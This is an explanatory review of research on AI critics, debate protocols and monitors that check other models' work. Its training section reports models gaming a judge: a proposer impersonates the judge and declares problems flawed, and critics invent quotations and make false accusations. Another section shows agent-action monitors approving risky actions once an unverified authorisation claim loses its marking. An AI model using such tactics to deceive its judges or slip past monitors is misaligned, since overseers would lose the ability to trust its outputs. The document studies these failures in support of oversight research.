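Copies that followed the others corrected slightly more mistakes than they introduced. Reasoning that persuaded the most resistant copies introduced slightly more errors than it corrected, though that difference could be due to chance. The majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning.

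Even 29% is probably too high as a measure of conformity. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions three times, its answers differed in 22% of comparisons. An answer that stayed the same on one repetition might therefore have changed on the next without any outside influence.

The number of correct peers strongly affected whether a copy answered correctly. In a test that used the ground truth to choose the peers' answers, copies were right 14% of the time when one of four peers was right, 61% when two were and 89% when three were. But the number of correct peers wasn't the only factor. Among copies with equal support for their first answer, 33% gave up a wrong answer for a right one when a peer offered it, while 24% gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

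*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) defines sycophancy in debates as excessive agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's task. A sycophantic debater abandons a right answer to match the others' wrong one, and a sycophantic judge repeats polished or confident text despite its errors. Sycophancy is difficult to diagnose from a transcript because a debater that switches to a wrong answer might have done so anyway, and one that switches to a right answer merely to agree looks as if it had reasoned well.

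Some tests show the model other participants' answers without any arguments. A prompt in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) lists seven previous participants who all gave the same wrong answer, C, and the model must reply with a single letter. The design follows Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with a unanimous wrong group in about 32% of trials. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed to some extent. They did so mainly when the suggested answer was close to their own, and ten peers often had no more effect than five. A plausible answer that is slightly wrong may therefore spread more easily than an obvious mistake.

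An error can also spread because one model keeps disagreeing. Becker and colleagues gave one of three debating models a false passage about the question. In any given disagreement, the other models were no more likely to switch to the misinformed model's answer than to anyone else's. But the misinformed model disagreed much more often, so the others had more chances to switch to its answer. On moral questions, the debates were 7 to 12 points less accurate than a vote over three separate answers with the same exposure to the passage.

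### When the critic believes the claim

A model assigned to argue against a claim may stop doing so if it judges the claim to be true. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) studied a system that rates political statements by asking one model to be critical, another to be balanced and a third to be charitable. A further model, Mistral Large, classified each text by the role it matched.

In a separate test of the critical role, Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed 30 statements five times each and rated their factual quality from −2 to +2. It stayed critical in about 78 of the 94 runs in which its rating was negative, but in none of the other 56. When asked to criticise the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, Gemini defended it in two of five runs. Dietrich says mainstream economic research supports that statement.

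Dietrich concludes that the model's view of the facts overrides its role. But the critic gave the ratings itself, so the result may show only that its ratings agree with its text. A critic that wrongly believed a statement would also rate it highly and defend it, so these figures can't show whether the critic was mistaken or yielded to good evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash also produced the fact-check reports that the critic read.

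Whether a critic should endorse a claim it was asked to test depends on how its output will be used. If the output is a verdict, the critic should approve a claim it finds sound, since objecting anyway would only add a false rejection. If the output is supposed to be the strongest case against the claim, a critic that changes sides without saying so leads the judge to treat the claim as if it had been challenged. This does most harm when the claim is false and the critic already accepts it, because the assigned role was the critic's only reason to look for contrary evidence.

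A critic can test a claim honestly by giving its best objection and saying separately whether it thinks the objection succeeds. Forcing the critic to keep its position is worse. The critic of the tree-building program kept to its assigned verdict and argued against its own correct finding.

### When a warning gets lost

A pipeline can record an approval that no critic gave. Tanveer's pipeline, for example, counted empty or unreadable reviews as acceptances.

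Summaries can create approvals too, by leaving out a reservation. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested monitors, which are models that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action. The 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard, should have required confirmed permission. One version of the accompanying note said that a planning agent asserted the action was authorised, and marked this as unverified. Another version said only that the action was authorised. The table shows how often five of the eleven monitors approved the risky actions:

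| Monitor | No mention of authorisation | Authorised, marked unverified | Authorised, no marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

Hu emphasises the jump between the last two columns. The marking made Qwen2.5-14B unusually cautious, which accounts for much of its jump, since it approved 75.1% of the actions when nobody mentioned authorisation. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, approved nearly everything once a note claimed authorisation, even with the marking.

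The marking often disappears in ordinary use. When five models shortened notes for storage, they lost the marking's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases. In a full pipeline with a summary and a stored note, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of risky actions, up from at most 5%.

However, the marking hadn't made these monitors good at telling safe actions from risky ones. They rejected 47% to 100% of safe requests with the marking in place and none without it. Llama-3.1-8B was about 9 times as likely to approve a safe action as a risky one before the notes passed through the pipeline, but only 1.2 times as likely afterwards.

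This experiment is about permissions, but a critique can lose its meaning in the same way. Suppose a critic writes that a proof looks right except for one lemma it couldn't check. If a summary leaves out the exception, the next stage receives an approval.

### Ten reviewers and one test

Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes using models to find security flaws in software. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, they reported a flaw known as a Bleichenbacher padding oracle. To exploit such a flaw, an attacker sends many altered versions of an encrypted message. The program reacts differently when an altered version happens to decrypt to data in the right format, called valid padding, and these reactions gradually reveal the secret. Ten reviewers, including one from a more capable tier of models, unanimously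 confirmed the flaw. (Agarwal sometimes writes that more than 80 agents endorsed it, but that is the number in the whole campaign.)

The flaw didn't exist. The reviewers had assumed that valid padding means the program has recovered the message's real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding gives a wrong key. Decryption then fails at the next check, and the attacker can't distinguish this failure from one caused by bad padding. A model in a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and ran three tests. The two with wrong keys returned identical values, which ruled out the attack.

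If each reviewer had independently approved 30% of false reports, all ten would have approved this one about six times in a million. They agreed because they shared an assumption. Agarwal thinks the assumption came from the models' training data, but the reviewers may also have picked it up from the report. Some of the reviewers who endorsed the finding had been assigned to attack it.

### Objections to sound work

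Critics also reject good work, as the critic in *ProofCouncil* did at every stage on a third FirstProof problem.

In Agarwal's project, reviewers unanimously rejected a real flaw in the lcms2 library because triggering it seemed to require at least 174 MB of data. A model with a different task searched for other ways to trigger it and found one that needed only 4.8 KB. The flaw later received an official vulnerability number. Across the project, reviewers rejected about 135 of roughly 171 reported flaws. Agarwal didn't measure how many of the rejected flaws were real, so the high rejection rate doesn't show that the reviewers were accurate.

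The transcripts from Elasky and colleagues show how a critic can invent a fault. In one code debate, the critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that reduced a counter after each pass, so it concluded that the program would print −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the omission, but the critic repeated the faulty trace. In a logic puzzle, Opus 4.6 worked out a row of the answer that matched the proposer's, then misread one of the proposer's 6s as a 7. It kept reporting a 7 even after the proposer quoted the row again.

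Critics rejected 1% to 3% of correct answers to the logic puzzles but 4% to 16% of those to the programming problems. The researchers suggest that it is easy to make a false trace of a program look plausible, while checking a false rule against the example grids quickly exposes it. However, different models reviewed the two kinds of task, which may explain the difference.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for a false reason. In the gpt-oss debate about a program that supposedly failed on the input 0, Elasky and colleagues write that the program had no special case for 0 and that the judge imagined one. But the program in their full transcript does have that special case and correctly prints 1, so the judge was right to dismiss the objection. The program was still wrong, because for an input of 4 it prints 16 instead of 20, so a system that recorded only verdicts would count this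 critic as correct.

Sometimes a critic appears to endorse a wrong answer because the benchmark's test is wrong. Elasky and colleagues found that mismatches between a task's instructions and its test were the largest source of apparent false endorsements by critics on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates with both ends included. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that produced ten, and the judge approved them, but both programs failed the test.

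### What an instruction to disagree can change

An instruction can change how readily a system approves something. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), a model acting as defence lawyer argued for the defendant at each stage of a simulated court decision. This cut the share of innocent defendants found guilty from 82.93% to 16.69%. Acquitting everyone would cut it to zero, so the figure means little without the share of guilty defendants acquitted.

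A critic's behaviour depends on both the wording of the prompt and the model. Dietrich's first prompt gave fact checks priority over roles, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the charitable role in only 10% of its texts. With a new prompt to look for a valid core even in refuted statements, it did so in 39%, and Mistral Large did so in 67%. Hu told monitors not to accept an authorisation unless someone had explicitly verified it. Some followed the distinction, some also rejected legitimate requests, and others kept approving unverified ones. Becker and colleagues had more success with a one-sentence warning about unreliable information. In debates that ended with a vote, it recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the passage was false and did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true.

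Asking for a concrete failure can lead a model to make one up. In another code debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly described a working program. The judge, prompted to build its own counterexample, wrote that the program overwrote the last item of a list, but the line just above the one it quoted prevents this.

Instructing a critic to disagree also can't make it able to tell a good objection from a bad one. In one logic puzzle, the proposer answered with a 20 by 20 grid that contained the puzzle's 10 by 10 input twice, at the top left and the bottom right. In the stage of its review meant for attacking the answer, the critic noted that the one example of the same size had no copy of the input at the bottom right. It then marked this objection as refuted because it couldn't work out what that corner should contain, though it didn't need to know this to show that the answer broke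 the pattern. The judge compared the answer with the examples, concluded that the input appears only once in each, and rejected the answer, which was wrong in 165 of its 400 cells.

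## What changes when models are trained to debate and to criticise?

Training a model against a critic can make its answers more accurate, because wrong answers earn less reward once the critic exposes them. But the critic earns reward by convincing the judge, whether or not its objections are true. In two experiments that trained critics this way, the critics learned to exploit the judge. A strict word limit prevented this in one of the experiments.

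### Debate as a training game

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. The judge's verdict is the reward used to train the debaters, and after training, a user can take the model's answer without holding a debate. Most of the experiments with weaker judges instead used existing models and tested whether a debate improved the judge's verdict.

The proposer and the critic have no reason to deceive the judge together, because one side's gain is the other's loss. For example, if the judge votes eight times and six votes favour the proposer, the proposer might get a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A proposer with a wrong answer should lose if the critic can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it. Repeated losses then make the model less likely to give such answers.

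However, the truth of an objection affects the reward only if it affects the judge's decision. If false objections persuade the judge more often than true ones, training produces more false objections.

Irving and colleagues tested the debate game on images of handwritten digits, with two agents competing to influence a classifier that received only a few pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. But the pixels were always genuine, whereas a debater using ordinary language can make things up.

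In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training teaches a model to choose correct answers.

### Critics trained to help people

Earlier work trained critics to help human evaluators. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people found more flaws in answers when they could read a model's critiques, and took only slightly longer. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but they also found more major and critical ones. The critic had learned from the same pool of evaluators, so it may mainly have pointed out flaws they could already recognise.

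The evaluators also gave answers lower ratings when they had this help. That is an improvement only if the answers deserved lower ratings.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to critique code, using human ratings of the critiques as the reward. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

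The critics also invented bugs. A critic that reports everything suspicious will catch more real bugs but raise more false alarms. Human ratings may not correct this, because a rater who can't tell that a bug is invented may reward the critic for finding it. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, so the people must have filtered out some false reports without losing many true ones.

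### How a proposer learns to fool its judge

Kenton and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. A weaker model with fixed weights, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The proposer, which gave the answers, started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

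The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where the answers replaced the judge.

Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The judge's verdicts also grew less accurate. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the proposer's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. The proposer also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

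Tricks like these may be easier to learn than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some questions. When they cut the training data to a fifth of its size, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, but the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its ability to earn reward.

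### Adding a critic

In the debate runs, the same model learned to play both proposer and critic. The critic read the solution and wrote one critique, and the judge then read both. The critic's reward was the share of votes that went against the proposer.

With a critic, the judge's reliability held steady for much longer, and the proposer stayed near its best accuracy instead of declining. The table shows the highest accuracy that each kind of training reached on problems outside the training set:

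| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. The researchers calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. Comparing peaks may also favour debate slightly, because accuracy stayed near its maximum for longer with a critic, which gave debate more chances to reach a high score by luck.

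Staying near peak accuracy matters more in practice than the extra 2 points. Someone training a model on questions without known answers can't tell when its accuracy starts to fall, so they may keep training long after the peak.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to prevent reward hacking without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking, and making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

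They then tested whether the reward could overcome a prompt telling the proposer to give wrong answers. Training still brought the proposer to about the same peak accuracy as before, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win. This is a mild test, as the researchers say, because an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than a goal the model has learned.

### What the critic learned

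Early in training, the critic often accepted a solution as correct. By the end it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, so the judge could rely only on the content of its objections.

The critic learned to make some useful criticisms, pointing out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble about wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, though these quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes.

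The word limit on critiques was essential. In early runs without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer text, so the proposer had little to gain by being right. Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced the critic's reward for exceeding them. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

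They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error.

A further experiment kept the proposer fixed and used the correct answers to reward the critic, either for labelling solutions correctly or for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to label solutions reasonably well, but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn much from it. If labelled examples are available, it might therefore be better to train a critic to give verdicts directly.

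### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated faster, and a single critique gave less protection. When the proposer could reply to the critique, it became nearly as accurate as one trained with a critique and the normal judge. Adding this reply did not help when the judge was the normal one.

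The arguments were poor. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. When the proposer could reply, it wrote in capital letters and made accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. An extra turn can therefore improve training without making either player more honest, and a trained debater's arguments are not necessarily safe to show to a user.

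### When false objections win

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment that had a less favourable result. The experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on easier maths problems with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The critic used harsh, emphatic language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

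The proposer kept improving while its judge got worse, which is possible because training needs only a reward that is higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones. For example, a hypothetical judge might approve 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 80% of solutions are right, its verdicts are correct only 35% of the time, but a right solution receives four times as much reward, on average, as a wrong one. A user would learn very little from this judge's rejections, because it rejects 80% of right solutions as well as 95% of wrong ones.

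The Gemini and Qwen results conflict less than they seem to, because the Gemini critic also overwhelmed its judge when there were no word limits. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, so the researchers had to weaken it by shortening its reasoning, while the Gemini model still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. Neither experiment varied these factors one at a time, so it is uncertain why the results differ.

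### Does the critic need training at all?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper substitute for training to find out which part of debate helps. It drew up to 50 solutions to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that each solution was right after reading each critique. Selecting the solutions with the best scores imitates training the proposer, and selecting the critiques that lower those scores most imitates training the critic. If J(a, c) is the judge's score for solution a after critique c, the ideal version of the procedure picks the solution with the highest value of

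min over c of J(a, c)

This is the solution that does best against its most damaging critique. In practice, the researchers mostly compared single samples with the best of 10, because stronger selection made the estimates noisy.

The main experiment covered 28 questions in programming, visual logic puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy, as reward hacking would. Adding a critic reversed this. But selecting the best critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. The researchers call this result inconclusive because the experiment was too small to detect modest gains. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and logic puzzles but hurt with formal proofs.

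One of their examples shows what selection can reward. A program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree. It used a formula that fitted the problem's one sample. For a starting point with two other points attached, the formula gives 6, but the right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one of the two points and reaching the other takes four more on average.

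One critique gave the right answer as 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being correct. Another calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance. Arcadia Alignment presents the first critique as having successfully computed a counterexample. The case is a counterexample, but the critique's value for it is wrong. The judge had to answer in one word without reasoning, so it was unlikely to detect the error.

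The three experiments compare as follows:

| | Gemini | Qwen | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selecting from many samples |
| Tasks | Harder maths | Easier maths | Code, logic puzzles, formal proofs |
| Effect on the proposer | Higher peak, little decline | More accurate | More accurate in most cases |
| Effect of improving the critic | Judge stayed reliable with word limits | Judge rejected more right answers | Little change in accuracy |

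The results directly disagree on one point, whether a fixed critic is enough. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, and they concluded that the critic must learn alongside the proposer. In the Claude experiment, a fixed critic provided most of the benefit. This may be because long training gives a proposer time to learn how to beat a fixed critic, while choosing the best of 10 solutions doesn't. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger selection of solutions might reveal a benefit from a better critic.

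### Flaws that neither side can find

All these experiments used answers that a program could check. The theoretical case for debate concerns claims far too large to check, and it depends on strong assumptions. Let q be a question, x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on the statements that the two sides make in turn, and H the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning approval. The proposer can always win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

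In words, the proposer can open with a statement that leaves it a good answer to whatever the critic replies, and so on to the end. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes many problems that could take impossibly long to calculate directly. Perfect play means each side finds the best statement whenever one exists, even if that would take more computation than any real model has.

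In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how this assumption fails. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error but give no clue to where it was. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Factoring gives a simple example. If a number with hundreds of digits is the product of two large primes, a fast test can show that it isn't prime without revealing its factors, and there is no known fast way to find them. A dishonest debater says the number is prime because neither the lower half nor the upper half of the possible range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that the claim about at least one half is false, but not which. If the honest debater challenges one half, the dishonest debater splits it and makes the same two claims again. Almost every small range that the judge could end up checking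 contains no factor, so the false claim nearly always survives.

The judge can't simply reject arguments of this kind. Suppose an honest debater has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, and the opponent says it probably contains a mistake somewhere. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds no mistakes. If one step in the proof were false, the same check would still find nothing 99% of the time. The judge can hardly tell the two cases apart, so it will approve falsehoods if it trusts such arguments and reject sound proofs if it distrusts them.

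Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than checking the test. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. They describe a general recipe for building one:

1. Choose a supporting claim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
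2. Argue that the claim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Repeat this many times.

The debater ends up either defending something true or relying on many false claims that are hard to identify. This can happen without anyone planning it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function probably contains bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are.

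### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the side facing a long argument no longer has to find the flaw. In their game:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. The prover breaks its case into smaller claims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
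4. The prover picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on the chosen claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

In the final round, the prover's reward is

a × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the person finds the claim true and 0 if not. The prover sets a to 1 to mark p as too low, −1 to mark it as too high, and 0 to mark it as about right. The estimator gets the opposite reward. In earlier rounds, v comes from the estimator's probabilities for the smaller claims, so the estimator loses if these are inconsistent with its probability for the larger one. The prover also starts with a small reward that depends on the probability the estimator gives the prover's answer.

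Suppose a dishonest prover offers 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side has any idea which. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 99%, while also stating that exactly one fails and that the whole argument is therefore wrong. If the prover bets that one of these probabilities is too low, it gains 0.01 with a probability of 99% and loses 0.99 with a probability of 1%. Its expected gain is

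0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

The critic now only has to be uncertain by the right amount. Under the old rules, it would have had to name the false claim, and would have succeeded once in 100 attempts.

But a dishonest estimator could say the same about a correct proof with 100 steps. Each estimate would be off by only 0.01, so an honest prover would gain little by challenging any of them. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small errors in the parts can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each part of such an argument is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

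A proof that needs all 100 of its steps has a ρ of 100. A case that rests on many studies can be much more stable. If two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, which gives a ρ of 4.

For a debate with d levels of smaller claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, provided that it can answer all the smaller claims. They also prove that some estimator can hold any prover to at most

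P(the prover's answer is right) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is an allowance that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Frequent wrong answers therefore reduce the prover's reward. This second result doesn't need stability. If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even if its conclusion is true. (The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability.)

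The guarantee may require a very large estimator. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, and η must be smaller than that to be useful. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is then more than 16 million. It also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level, and for ten claims this factor is about a billion. These are upper limits, so a real estimator could be far smaller. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that the estimator's effort is comparable to the prover's, except when there are very few claims at each level.

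The proof also doesn't show how to train the estimator. It builds one by repeatedly correcting the probabilities that the prover can tell apart from the truth, which requires knowing the truth.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes pointed out that the stability condition excludes arguments that need every step to be right. The difficulty was always telling honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both doesn't do that. Irving agreed, and added that the estimator must have roughly the same abilities as the prover, because a stronger prover could hide things that the estimator has no way to detect.

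### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on questions about long stories. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Two larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims in place of a person. The estimator learned to match its probabilities to those verdicts, and the prover learned from the game's rewards.

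Guan and Hou report that the agents adopted strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or carried no information. Their example from a 3-billion-parameter version fits the second description. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story, and the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. During training, the estimator's errors fluctuated without clear improvement, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

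There is little evidence that the prover learned to exploit anything. Its behaviour barely changed from the original model's, and it was updated only every fifth round in training that lasted up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural rather than a result of small scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among its likely causes.

They did not test obfuscated arguments either. A direct test would use arguments with hidden flaws and models that can already break a claim into relevant parts and estimate how likely each part is to be true.

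## What makes a check independent, and how can a pipeline be tested?

A check is independent to the extent that whatever caused the proposer's error doesn't also make the critic more likely to miss it. Independence is separate from skill. A weak critic from another company may make quite different mistakes from the proposer and still miss most errors, while a copy of a strong proposer may catch many slips but share all its misunderstandings.

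Pipeline builders try to make critics independent in four ways. They start the critic in a fresh context without the conversation behind the claim, withhold information such as the original request or other reviewers' verdicts, use a different model, or supply evidence from outside any model, such as test output. The first three remove possible causes of a shared mistake. Only outside evidence can expose a mistake that every model makes, as when ten reviewers agreed on a flaw in OpenSSL and a test run disproved it.

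### A fresh session or a second model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared the first three methods. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions it then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song ran ten kinds of review for 90 sessions each, 900 in total, and a program matched the reported faults to the planted errors. The table shows average F1, which here combines the share of planted errors found and the share of reported faults that matched one:

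| Reviewer | Saw the original request | Saw only the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 27.1% | – |
| Same model, asked again in that session | 21.7% | – |
| Same model, new session | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |

A fresh session alone made little difference. The same model scored 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the artifact, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The reviewer in the new session also didn't see the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the session. When it did see the request, it scored 23.8%, below ordinary self-review. Only a second review in the same session was significantly worse than a fresh one.

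Withholding the request raised F1 for three of the four models. Song suggests that a reviewer who has the requirements may only check the artifact against them and overlook other faults. But the largest gain, 4.8 points for the same model in a new session, could be chance, and Song didn't test the other gains.

The clearest result is that one fresh review by Claude Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two fresh reviews by Claude Opus found 64 (42.7%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Song based the comparison on the run in which Claude Opus did best, finding 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Even so, the worst mixed pair in any combination of runs (44.7%) beat the best pair of Claude reviews.

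The two reviewers still tended to miss the same errors. In the main comparison, Claude Opus found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have had about 24 in common and found 96 together. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

### The records Song left out

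Before the analysis, Song audited the session records and excluded 44. Thirty came from one run of same-session self-review. Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced the descriptions of faults in that run, because 92% of them appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. The other 14 were failed calls to other models, which had timed out, crashed or returned unreadable text. The original scoring had counted these calls as reviews that found nothing.

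The first exclusion changes a conclusion. Including the suspect run lowers the same-session review score from 27.1% to 24.5% and makes the advantage of a fresh session look much stronger (p = 0.021 before correction for multiple comparisons). Song had reported such an advantage in an earlier paper. The remaining same-model records also lack raw output, so Song describes them as unverified.

The matching program also makes the results less certain. It could credit a reviewer for pointing at the right line without identifying the error. If a reviewer found a real fault that nobody had planted, the program counted it as a false alarm. It also compared keywords with Korean descriptions, although 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the first run were in English.

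### Different, or just more capable?

In Song's result, GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as two reviews by Claude Opus. On 29 of the artifacts, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The design can't separate the two explanations because one model wrote all the artifacts. Every change of reviewer from Claude Opus to another model also changed the reviewer's skill. To separate them, several models would each have to write artifacts and review both their own and the other models' work. If independence matters, every reviewer should do worse on its own work than its skill on the other models' work would predict.

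The planted errors are a problem here too, because they didn't come from Claude Opus's own misunderstandings. A fresh Claude session therefore had no special reason to miss them. An experiment on independence needs to use the proposer's natural errors, because a similar critic is likely to share them.

The tutorial results suggest that using a different model as the reviewer helped in itself. All six reviews by other models scored higher (30.1% to 42.1%) than all four kinds of review by Claude Opus (17.4% to 24.5%), including the one by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did no better than Claude Opus overall. On code, however, a fresh Claude review scored highest.

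The opposite can happen when the different models are weaker. In *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), panels of three models looked for planted bugs in short programs and decided by majority vote. A panel of three Claude models caught 98% of the bugs and raised false alarms on 27% of the clean programs. A mixed panel replaced the two stronger Claude models with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, so that its models came from three companies. It also caught 98% of the bugs but raised false alarms on 47% of the clean programs.

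*When Does Verification Pay Off?* comes closer to the design Song lacked, because its models checked their own and other models' solutions on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving problems approved wrong answers from themselves or their own family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. A model also approved more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled its own.

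This pattern may arise partly because some errors are harder to detect than others. A strong model's wrong answers are mostly on hard questions, while the other families include weak models whose mistakes are easier to spot. The study supports using a critic from another family, but it probably overstates the benefit.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies can still share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with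 13% for random choices.

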